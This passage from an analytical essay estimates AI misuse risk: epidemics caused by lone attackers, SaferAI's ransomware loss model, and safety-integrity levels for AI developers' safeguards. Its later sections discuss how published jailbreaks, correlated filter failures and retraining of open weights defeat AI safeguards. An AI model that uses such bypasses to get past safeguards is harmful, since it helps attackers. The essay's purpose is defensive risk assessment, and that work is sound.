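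The estimate also leaves out most ways of misusing AI in biology, including misuse by larger groups or state weapons programmes, and attacks with agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. Righetti replies that a narrow scope allows more depth, and that his result is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. That choice makes sense for measuring uplift, but the result is a lower bound only if the estimate for lone attackers is not too high.

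Another objection is that intent changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and a widely reported attack could inspire others. Righetti gives this as a reason for his wide ranges. His model doubles R by judgement, but he suggests that future models should make R depend on L. He also applies a single average rate to every year, so the model can't represent a wave of attempts.

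Finally, nobody has ever carried out such an attack, so there is no record to check the result against. The recomputed figures imply that someone would release a working virus about once in 115 years today and once in 15 years with AI. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 50% chance of no attack in ten years. Failed attempts would be much more common. If R applies to everyone in the three groups, about 2.6 people a year would already be spending at least a month trying to make a virus for this purpose. Police and intelligence agencies may have private records of such plots, and Righetti thinks they can narrow down R in more ways than outside researchers can.

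## Estimating the losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Security companies, governments and police regularly publish figures on cyberattacks, so analysts have more data on them than on epidemics caused by lone attackers. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used such figures to estimate yearly losses. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack.

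Murray and colleagues point out that AI developers set limits on what their models can do rather than on the harm the models may cause. They want to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare such an estimate with a limit on harm. The US aviation regulator already sets limits of this kind, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

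### Nine scenarios and four factors

SaferAI defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method:

| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Tricks a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Buy stolen passwords, copy a company's data and threaten to publish it |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Steal passwords through phishing emails and sell them |
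| About ten criminals with up to $1 million | Overload the website of a bank or retailer |
| About ten criminals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| About ten criminals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large company |
| State-level hacking unit | Cuts off power in part of a regional electricity network |
| State-level hacking unit | Cuts off power in part of a much larger network |
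| Top hacking unit of a leading state | Steals designs from a weapons manufacturer |

For each scenario, the expected loss per year is

loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

The first three factors are N, a and s from the earlier formula for successful attacks. SaferAI estimates all four factors first for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI, then for attackers with increasingly capable AI models.

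SaferAI left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the nine results don't measure what share of cyberattacks AI makes worse.

### A ransomware scenario without AI

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In SaferAI's fully documented example, a ten-person group uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operator, which takes a share of the ransom. The group breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a known software flaw, copies the company's data and then encrypts it.

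To estimate the number of such groups, SaferAI starts with 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who work with ransomware operators. It assumes that 200 of them are ten-person groups, that 40% of these attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40. The starting figure may be too low, because it covers the affiliates of only eight of the roughly 80 operators that SaferAI thinks exist.

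SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A ten-person group has time for about 150. SaferAI inferred 350 from figures on past successes, and a group that wants one ransom payment a month would need 400. SaferAI chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

For the chance of success, it used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an attack:

| Step | Chance of success |
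|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious software | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems and files | 85% |
| Spread to other computers | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the infected computers | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files and disable backups | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in repairs and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom over all victims is $165,000. The expected loss is then

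10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year.

About four-fifths of this is the cost of recovery, so a count of ransom payments would miss most of the harm.

The calculation gives each group about 13 successes a year, from 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate, but this number is uncertain. SaferAI also cites data on two large ransomware operations, LockBit and RansomHub, which imply three to six victims per affiliate per year. It defines an affiliate as a whole group but treats these figures as three to four successes per person, or about 35 for a group of ten. Only its court-case data, on two men who each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, are clearly per person. The expected loss is about $29 million if a group succeeds 3.5 times a year and about $285 million if it succeeds 35 times.

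A rough check against worldwide ransom payments supports a figure between 3.5 and 35 successes per group. SaferAI assumes that about 3,000 people work as affiliates. It also assumes, crudely, that they all earn about the same as the 100 people in its ten groups. Worldwide ransom payments would then be about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. On the same assumptions, 3.5 successes per group would give about $170 million and 35 would give $1.7 billion.

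### When the previous step is enough

The chance of completing every step of an attack is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …,

where s₁ means that the first step succeeds and the vertical bar means "given that". To keep its questions simple, SaferAI asked experts for the chance of each step given only that the previous step had succeeded.

This shortcut is correct if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. An expert who hears that the attacker has spread to other computers then knows that the attacker also broke in. The shortcut is also correct if knowing about the earlier steps wouldn't change the expert's estimate of the attacker's chances. But SaferAI says the steps don't have to happen in the listed order, and when they don't, the shortcut can fail.

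Suppose half of all attackers can evade the antivirus software. Those attackers can all encrypt the files, and the others can't. Half of each group can find the files. The true chance that an attacker can do all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 25%. An expert who knows only that an attacker has found the files will give a 50% chance of encrypting them. Using that estimate instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, half the true figure.

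SaferAI justifies the shortcut by saying that failure at any step makes the whole attack fail. That is also true in this example, so it doesn't justify the shortcut on its own. The shortcut also requires the experts to understand "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attacker has completed every step up to that point.

### From test scores to losses

SaferAI used two benchmarks to represent an AI model's ability. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have an AI model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can estimate the risk from its score without asking the experts again.

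Models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best result SaferAI found for detecting the flaws in BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would take the sum past 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the first 14. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks.

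The two benchmarks also don't measure how well a model can deceive people, a skill the invoice scam requires. Experts have to use a model's hacking ability to guess how convincing its emails would be.

### Nine experts with fifty questions each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

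To save time, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Four of the nine steps therefore stay at their original values, and the chance that all four succeed is 59%. Even if AI made the other five steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise only from 6.4% to 59%, or about ninefold.

Experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no obvious limit. When experts had to imagine a more capable AI model, they disagreed more about quantities but not about probabilities.

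The experts disagreed partly about what holds criminals back. On the number of groups, some argued that the hard part for newcomers is being accepted by a ransomware operator, which AI doesn't help with. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an operator, using ransomware code that is already public. On the number of attempts, experts agreed that AI could greatly shorten the technical work, but some doubted that groups would want to attack more often, because this would draw attention to them.

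An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. For each expert, SaferAI measured the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group average. It averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some probably gave ranges that were too narrow or too wide. One expert also gave an estimate that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

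To combine the answers, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor and runs a simulation like Righetti's. Each run uses a single expert's estimates, so an expert who expects AI to help at every step will produce high totals. Mixing different experts' estimates within a run would hide this.

The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. SaferAI acknowledges that its method may miss rare but extremely expensive attacks.

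### Simulated experts

Human experts would have had to make thousands of estimates to cover all nine scenarios, so SaferAI used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight. It instructed the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where SaferAI could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The factors are multiplied, so if the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. SaferAI reports that the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more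 than ten times larger.

The simulated experts were also less consistent. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because five versions of one model are not very different.

The nine human experts are a small group who chose to take part, so their higher estimates may be wrong. But nearly all the results below come from the simulated experts, and those results are too low if the human estimates are closer to the truth.

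### Results for the AI of October 2025

SaferAI estimated that the risk in seven of the nine scenarios was higher with the best AI models available in October 2025 than without AI. The amateur invoice scam had the largest relative increase. The increases showed no clear pattern by the attackers' skill, so the results don't suggest that AI mainly helps either beginners or experts.

The estimated risk fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would mislead such skilled attackers or get in their way. SaferAI found a second cause in the way it had calculated the averages. For quantities, it uses a distribution with the mean

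(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose that, without AI, the most likely value of some quantity is 10, with a range from 1 to 100 and a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks that AI helps slightly might answer 12, with a range from 8 to 16 and a mean of 12. The most likely value has gone up but the mean has roughly halved, because the expert ignored how uncertain the original estimate was. At least part of the apparent fall in risk is therefore an error.

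The $102 million figure probably understates the average loss without AI, because SaferAI got it by multiplying the most likely values rather than the means. The most likely number of groups was ten, but if the lowest and highest possible numbers are 1 and 40, the same formula gives a mean of 13.5.

SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Since the factors multiply, it compared their logarithms. If AI quadruples the number of attackers and doubles their chance of success, the risk rises eightfold, which is three doublings. Two come from the number of attackers, so that factor accounts for two-thirds of the change. No single factor dominated, but the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario. In the simulated experts' reasoning, attackers would hold back to avoid the police, or would lack the equipment for more attacks.

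Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so SaferAI used them to look for signs that AI helps attackers move on to larger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity networks, AI drew more attackers towards large targets, but successful attacks still increased more on small ones.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers them more useful for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to address first. But comparisons can also mislead, because the error in the averages affected some scenarios more than others.

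The results for "current" AI are also out of date. They assume a model that solves about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench, but by April 2026 a model had taken over an entire simulated company network by itself. SaferAI's estimates for a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks may now be a better guide. These estimates are considerably higher, but the human experts were also least certain about them.

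### Attackers and defenders who respond

The model treats the four factors as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. SaferAI acknowledges that it has no detailed model of defence and that criminals, victims and the police adapt to each other quickly. It left out new defences because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

Adaptation by attackers and defenders can change the estimated loss a great deal. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success in the ransomware scenario and nothing else changes. The expected loss rises from $102 million to about $205 million a year, and each group's income from ransoms rises from $2.1 million to $4.2 million. If the higher income attracts ten more groups, the loss doubles again to about $410 million. If companies then fix their software faster and the chance of success falls to 4%, the loss falls to about $130 million. The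 experts can raise their estimate of the number of groups when they imagine a better AI model, but they estimate each factor separately and don't see how profitable their other estimates would make the attack.

An alternative is to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. They could account for higher profits attracting more criminals, companies and governments reacting once losses become serious, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. They could also use everything they know about the AI model instead of two test scores. Agreement on the separate factors may also be misleading, because experts who agree on every factor could still disagree about the total. They would then have to disagree with how the estimate combines the factors, and this disagreement would not be visible in the final figure.

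The case for separate questions is that they are easier to answer. Two experts may give different totals because they imagined different attacks, and nobody can tell this from the totals. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide which step of an attack to make harder. The model could include links between the factors, such as the effect of profits on the number of groups, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link with little evidence. An expert who gives a total has to account for the same links mentally, which may be no more accurate than leaving them out.

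Asking experts for separate factors makes mistakes easier to find, as with the number of successes per group, but asking for the total is less likely to leave out something important, so neither approach is clearly better. The same experts could do both, and a large gap between their two answers would suggest that the model is missing something.

SaferAI's estimate also leaves out the effect of safeguards on AI models. It assumes that attackers can use everything a model can do, because people still find ways around the safeguards. SaferAI suggests that a later version could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability should multiply only the increase in losses caused by AI. If AI would raise losses from $102 million to $205 million, and attackers get access half the time, the expected loss is about $154 million. Halving the whole $205 million would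 imply that safeguards also prevent half of the attacks that criminals carry out without AI.

### Comparing the estimates with real losses

Forecasts of cybercrime, unlike forecasts of epidemics, can be compared with new data every year. Murray and colleagues see this as a major advantage of using numbers. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and reported losses barely change, analysts know they have to revise the model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for 2026 yet.

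A smaller error would be hard to detect. Ransom payments vary greatly from year to year even without a change in AI. In surveys that SaferAI cites, the average payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and a later survey found it had fallen by half. Many victims also keep attacks secret, and public statistics rarely separate companies by size or attacks by method, so the losses from a single scenario are hard to isolate. If AI doubled those losses, a year or two of data probably wouldn't show it.

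## Rebuilding the risk graph for deliberate misuse

The estimates for epidemics and ransomware are yearly figures, like the demand rate in a risk graph, so an analyst could try to put them into the graph and read off a safety integrity level for an AI developer's safeguards. The adapted graph below is an illustration, not a published method, and its tolerable risk is assumed. Its protective function is everything the developer does to stop threat actors from using the model, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans.

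### Replacing the parameters one at a time

Consequence, C, can stay because it still means the expected number of deaths if the event happens, but it needs more levels, for instance one for each factor of ten. In Torres-Echeverria's example, the top level begins just above one expected death, so a burst vessel that kills two people and an epidemic that kills two million would get the same rating. The layout of a plant limits how many people a burst vessel can kill, whereas attackers can choose a more harmful weapon as their abilities improve.

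The demand rate, W, becomes N × a, the number of threat actors multiplied by the attempts each makes per year. The unit is the same, and the analyst again leaves out the protective function by estimating how many people would try with an unguarded model. The original W already allows for the chance that other layers of protection work, but N × a counts every serious attempt, including hopeless ones, and the analyst accounts for the obstacles later.

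Exposure, F, is not useful for an epidemic because everyone is always exposed. The adapted graph replaces it with s, the probability that an attacker with the model's full help completes the technical work. The multiplication still works because s is also a probability, but s describes the attackers rather than the victims. F needs only two levels, while s can vary by many orders of magnitude and can change whenever a developer releases a new model.

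Avoidance, P, becomes b, the chance that the remaining bottlenecks fail to stop the attack. P is the chance that people cannot escape once the protection has failed. b keeps part of that meaning because it includes the chance that an outbreak spreads instead of dying out, but it also covers the chance that police officers and suppliers fail to stop the attacker before anyone is in danger. One of the original rules for P is worth keeping. A team may count on escape only if people have a separate way to escape. Similarly, an analyst should count a bottleneck only if it would still work after the developer's safeguards have failed.

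| Original parameter | Replacement | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|
| C, consequence | C, with more levels | Yes |
| W, demand rate | N × a, attempts per year | Mostly; other layers of protection move to b |
| F, exposure | s, technical success with AI | No |
| P, failure to escape | b, failure of the remaining bottlenecks | Partly |

The required risk reduction is then

N × a × s × b ÷ tolerable frequency,

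which is Wass's division turned upside down. C determines the tolerable frequency.

### An epidemic on the adapted graph

All the parameters come from Righetti's GovAI estimate of epidemics caused by lone attackers. The values below are for AI models without safeguards that have passed his capability threshold. The value of N × a is based on the assumption that his rate of attempts applies to everyone in a group. The chance of making a virus is s, and b combines the practical obstacles with the chance that the virus spreads.

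| Group | N × a | s | b | Epidemics per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 40% | 13.4% | 0.241% |
| Science graduates | 1.2 | 11% | 6.6% | 0.871% |
| Others | 4 | 1% | 6.6% | 0.264% |
| All | 5.2 | | | 1.376% |

Suppose the tolerable frequency is one epidemic every 100,000 years. An analyst who rated each group as a separate hazard would find that the three groups need risk reduction factors of 241, 871 and 264, which are all SIL 2. Together, the groups need a factor of 1,376, which is SIL 3. The analyst therefore has to add up the groups' frequencies before dividing by the tolerable frequency, or give each group only a share of the tolerable frequency, as Wass does with the scenarios at one site. Otherwise, splitting the attackers into more groups could lower the requirement.

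With the same tolerable frequency, the published figures from Righetti's simulation give:

| Estimate with AI | Chance of an epidemic per year | Required reduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 90% range | 0.15% | 150 | SIL 2 |
| Median | 1.05% | 1,050 | SIL 3 |
| High end of the 90% range | 12.75% | 12,750 | SIL 4 |

The high end is 85 times the low end, so the range covers three of the four levels. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards can be allowed to fail one time in 150 or only one time in 12,750. The median is so close to a boundary that an estimate 5% lower would give SIL 2. The specialists and forecasters who reviewed Righetti's draft gave a median estimate of 0.6%, which requires a 600-fold reduction, also SIL 2.

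If Righetti's uncertainty is right, a requirement based on the median has an even chance of being too weak. The expected number of epidemics depends on the mean, which is about 2.6% a year if the uncertainty is roughly lognormal. Using the mean would require reducing the risk by a factor of 2,600, which is still SIL 3. A regulator who wanted to be 95% confident that the requirement was strong enough would use the high end and require SIL 4.

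Popov had the same difficulty with cyberattacks on an electric motor built to the car industry's strictest integrity level. He had no credible data on attacks, so he proposed varying the uncertain parameters over a plausible range to see how the result changes. In the epidemic example, the attempt rate is an obvious parameter to vary. With the lowest rate that Righetti's appendix gives for people without PhDs, the risk with AI is about 0.30% a year, and the required reduction falls to a factor of 300.

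### The choice of criterion

Wass derived the frequency of once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills one person, but an epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people on average. For an accident that kills 50, Wass aims for once in 50,000 years. If the tolerable frequency fell from there in proportion to the number of deaths, an epidemic of this size would be tolerable once in 2.5 billion years. The median estimate would then have to be reduced by a factor of about 26 million, far beyond SIL 4. The British regulator did not design its scale for disasters of this size, so the result should not be taken literally. But it shows that once in 100,000 years is a lenient target by the standards of the chemical industry.

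A more modest aim is to return the risk to 0.15% a year, the median estimate without advanced AI help. This means reducing it from 1.05% by a factor of 7, which is below SIL 1. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about whether the developer needs SIL 3 or no SIL at all, if one wants to make epidemics very rare and the other only wants to keep AI from making them more likely.

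The factor of 7 also makes the second aim look easier than it is. Safeguards can remove only the risk that the model adds. If they fail with probability q, the total risk per year is

0.15% + q × 0.90%.

Safeguards that fail one time in seven leave a risk of 0.28%, almost twice the baseline, and only perfect safeguards would bring the risk back to 0.15%. Dividing works for the vessel because it causes no accident unless the protection fails, but attackers can cause an epidemic without the AI model, so some risk remains even if the model's safeguards work every time.

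For the same reason, no safeguard on the model could reduce the total risk to once in 100,000 years, because the baseline alone is 150 times higher. A developer could instead be held to a limit on the added risk. Reducing the added risk from 0.90% to 0.001% would take a factor of 900, which falls within SIL 2. If the limit were a tenth of the baseline, the factor would be 60, which falls within SIL 1. These figures are approximate, since 0.90% is the difference between two medians.

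### Estimating in factors of ten

Each integrity level covers a factor of ten, so an analyst may not need inputs more precise than that. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The paper adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors trace pathways from what an AI system can do, through intermediate steps, to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms.

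The method covers both incompetence-based hazards, in which the system fails at something people want, and competence-based hazards, in which it succeeds at something they don't want. A model that helps an attacker while working as designed is a competence-based hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, and consider them harder to assess because an assessor cannot find them by checking the system against its specification.

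Assessors look for such hazards by imagining one capability at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asking what harm would become possible. This method could miss an attack with two hard steps, so Wisakanto and colleagues also examine how pairs of capabilities, knowledge and access might combine.

For misuse, an assessor could multiply three probabilities along a pathway: that the model has the capability, that someone misuses it if so, and that the misuse causes the harm. If the assessor puts these in the bands 10% to 100%, 1% to 10% and 1% to 10%, the product is between 0.001% and 1%. With a tolerable risk of 0.001%, the risk would need to be reduced by a factor of between 1 (no protection) and 1,000 (the top of SIL 2).

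The three true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their bands. If each were equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others, the middle 90% of the products would span a factor of about 46. But an assessor who overestimates what attackers can do will probably overestimate both the chance of misuse and the chance of harm, so the errors may not be independent. Bands show how imprecise the estimates are, but the assessor still has to decide how the errors are related.

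### When safeguards change the number of attempts

The original graph treats W as fixed, but Righetti doubles the attempt rate for people without PhDs when AI improves their chances of success. If safeguards remove that help and people know it, some of the additional attempts should disappear too.

Suppose that safeguards that fail one time in 100 also cut the number of attempts to a tenth. Together, these effects would reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. That is almost enough for the median estimate, even though the adapted graph requires safeguards that fail only one time in 1,050.

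Displacement has the opposite effect. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of attackers from using the model, but a fifth of the stopped attackers find an equally capable unguarded model. Out of every 1,000 attackers, 10 get past the safeguards and 198 get the same help elsewhere, so the risk that AI adds falls only by a factor of 4.8. Perfect safeguards would reduce it by a factor of 5, so moving from SIL 2 to SIL 4 would reduce the risk very little further.

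An analyst can allow for both effects by estimating the number of attempts separately for each strength of safeguard. The graph then no longer gives a target in one pass, because the analyst has to assume a safeguard, estimate how attackers would respond to it, calculate the risk, and repeat with other safeguards until the risk is tolerable. If displacement is common enough, no safeguard on that one model will make the risk tolerable.

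### One bypass, many attackers

The average failure probability of an AI safeguard can rise overnight if one person finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals, and publishes it for others to use. The jailbreak may have worked since the model's release but done no harm because nobody had found it. For software in general, *The Notion of Security Risk* distinguishes dangerous states that a system enters by itself with a certain frequency from attacks, where the chances of harm depend on who knows about the weakness.

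In an invented example, an attacker who works alone gets past the safeguards one time in 1,000. There is also a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a bypass that works for everybody, and the developer needs a month to fix it. On average, a working bypass is public 0.83% of the time:

| Situation | Average failure probability | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bypass | 0.1% | 1,000 |
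| Shared bypass, attempts at the usual rate | 0.93% | 107 |
| Shared bypass, five times the usual rate while it works | 4.3% of the usual number of attempts | 23 |

The safeguards resist a lone attacker equally well in every row, but the last row reaches only SIL 1. A developer who tested the safeguards with people working separately would measure the 0.1% and miss most of the risk.

Engineers write β for the share of failures that have a common cause. A rough value is often good enough. In the pressure protection example from The 61508 Association, raising β for the three sensors from 10% to 15%, with a similar change for the input modules, only lowers the risk reduction from 777 to 717.

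For AI safeguards, β can matter much more. Suppose two filters check every answer, and each misses one harmful answer in 100. If they fail independently, both miss a harmful answer one time in 10,000. With a β of 10%, both miss it about one time in 925, and with a β of 100%, one time in 100. An engineer can estimate β for valves from how much their design, location and maintenance have in common. For the filters, β also depends on how hard attackers search for requests that defeat both.

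β describes parts that fail together on one demand. A published bypass also connects separate demands, because later attackers can succeed with the same method. A stuck valve has a similar effect until somebody repairs it. But if the vessel needs its valve once in 20 years and a technician tests it every year, the technician will probably find the fault before the vessel needs the valve again. If attackers make several attempts a year and news of a bypass spreads within hours, the developer may not have time to fix it before the next attempt.

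### Barriers the developer does not control

The owner of a chemical plant can usually change the vessel, the shutdown system and the number of people nearby. An AI developer can change s and perhaps influence N × a, but has little control over b. In Righetti's scenario, b depends partly on how companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, whether the police notice the attacker, and how well the virus spreads.

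If these barriers became ten times more effective, the required reduction for the median estimate would fall from 1,050 to 105, which is one level lower, with no change to the AI model. If a government then cut the budget for enforcing the screening, a developer that had met the target could fall short of it. A target for the whole chain would make more sense than a target for the developer alone, but somebody would have to divide it among organisations in many countries and check that each did its part.

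The barriers may also depend on the model. Righetti considers AI that could help attackers get around DNA screening and avoid the police. An analyst who counts the screening as a bottleneck should first test whether the model without safeguards helps people get past it. If it does, a safeguard failure could raise both s and b, but the adapted graph treats b as fixed.

### Repairing protection after release

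The yearly test misses some valve faults, so the formulas The 61508 Association teaches include a second interval for those faults, which ends when someone restores the equipment to "as new" condition.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do something similar by fixing a bypass, banning accounts or withdrawing the model. This is impossible once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, because anyone can keep a copy that later fixes don't reach. The second interval therefore never ends for the safeguards built into those copies.

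If nobody can fix the bypass in the previous example, it is available on average for about 22% of the first five years and 38% of the first ten. The risk reduction over five years is then less than a factor of 5, which is below SIL 1. Even this is optimistic, because people with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Published weights can also undermine the safeguards on other models. Wisakanto and colleagues warned in 2025 that closed models were only slightly ahead of open ones, so dangerous capabilities could spread before anyone had developed adequate safeguards. A developer that meets a target at release may therefore no longer meet it once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

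### Earlier attempts for cars and aircraft

Security engineers adapted safety methods for attackers before anyone needed them for AI models. The car project EVITA combined the severity of an attack with its "attack probability" and, where people could get hurt, with whether the driver could still control the car. Severity and control correspond to consequence and avoidance in the original risk graph. But EVITA derived the attack probability from the effort an attack takes, so its risk levels aren't based on a yearly frequency.

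In 2015, a group led by Georg Macher presented SAHARA, a method for security-aware hazard and risk analysis. The analyst rates the resources and know-how an attack needs and how critical the threat is, then uses a table to convert these ratings into a security level. Threats that could endanger lives also go into the ordinary safety analysis. Safety and security engineers can therefore work from a shared list of dangers, but the method doesn't estimate how many people would attack.

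The car industry's joint standard, ISO/SAE 21434, uses a risk value rather than a security level of this kind, as Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) point out in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*. They renamed the security level in their own method, HEAVENS, to match. Torok, Szalay and Saghi kept closer to functional safety, reworking the car industry's integrity levels into combined safety and security levels and determining acceptable hazard rates for them. An acceptable rate is only one of the two numbers in Wass's division, so an analyst would still need the rate of attacks.

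Aviation came closest to the risk graph. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) describes a scheme with five categories of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". A countermeasure's security level depends on how many categories it lowers the likelihood of an attack. Lowering it from "frequent" to "extremely remote", a drop of three, earns level B, and a drop of four would earn level A.

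The scheme still requires someone to estimate how likely the attack is at the start. Blanquart and colleagues see this as the main difference from safety, where engineers can derive the required level from the severity of a failure and an agreed limit on its probability. The likelihood of an attack depends on the attackers' motivation, skills and equipment, and on what becomes public about the system's weaknesses, none of which designers can fully control or predict.

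Blanquart and colleagues also divide a security level into effectiveness (how well a countermeasure resists attack when it works properly) and conformity (how confident people can be that it works as intended). The distinction matters for AI safeguards because a filter may contain no programming errors and still let through a harmful request that someone has reworded. A SIL for software is a claim that it was developed carefully, so it provides a lot of information about conformity but little about effectiveness.

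### The dispute over security levels for railways

The most direct attempt to import risk reduction factors into security failed. It appeared in a 2015 draft of IEC 62443-3-2, part of a series of security standards for industrial control systems. A team would rate the likelihood and impact of a threat from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings to get a risk R. Dividing R by a tolerable risk of 4 would give a "cyber security risk reduction factor", and the required security level would be

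the whole-number part of (R ÷ 4 − ¼), up to a maximum of 4.

Jens Braband, who works on railway safety at Siemens, criticised the draft in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016). Nobody had justified the tolerable risk of 4. The ratings were also only ranks, so the team could just as well have called them A to E, and B times C has no meaning. He showed that in a similar method, two scenarios whose ratings have the same product can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. He called the result "pseudo-quantification" and thought it dangerous because users would no longer need to think about security in qualitative terms.

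The size of the factors supports him. The largest possible R is 25, which gives a risk reduction factor of 6.25. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, begins at a factor of 10, so the highest security level would correspond to less protection than SIL 1.

The draft was also inconsistent with the rest of the series, which defines security levels by the type of attacker they protect against. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialised skills. The series allows a different level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as access control and confidentiality, but the formula gives one number for all of them.

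The draft did not pass the vote, and the committee had to start again. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, attributes this mainly to the draft's poor fit with the other parts of the series and its theoretical errors. He adds that quantifying risk reduction in IT security the way safety engineers do seems to be a fallacy. Targeted attacks are not random, and the discovery of one vulnerability can change the risk immediately. A safety authority also has to approve a railway system, and it is hard to base an approval on subjective probabilities.

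The adapted graph avoids the error of multiplying ranks because its inputs are rates and probabilities. The objection about approval still applies, because the attempt rate for epidemics is a subjective estimate, and two reasonable analysts could choose values that lead to different levels. A developer who wanted a weaker requirement could pick the lower value, and a regulator would have little evidence to refute it.

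In *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?* (2016), Braband finds no simple match between security levels and SILs, which overlap only at the lowest level. The series lists 41 requirements for security level 1. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter. Above that level, security levels are ranked by how capable an attacker the system must resist, and SILs by how rarely it may fail. Braband also notes that most reported cyberattacks on railways had interrupted services without endangering anyone, so the industry had little experience for estimating how often worse attacks would occur.

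A German railway guideline offers an alternative that Braband supports. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers the system has to withstand, and score those attackers' resources and know-how from 2 to 4. An attacker with medium resources (3) and extensive know-how (4) leads to a preliminary security level of 4. The level drops by one if the attacker would have to come to the site, could be traced, or could do only limited damage, and by no more than one even if all three are true. For safety systems, the guideline keeps confidentiality and availability at level 1 because they contribute little to preventing accidents.

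Braband acknowledges the criticism that this approach concentrates too much on the attacker's abilities and may overlook some attack scenarios. He therefore adds a check with an ordinary risk matrix. The team rates each scenario in words and strengthens particular requirements until all the risks are acceptable. It still has to judge likelihood, but without converting that judgement into a risk reduction factor.

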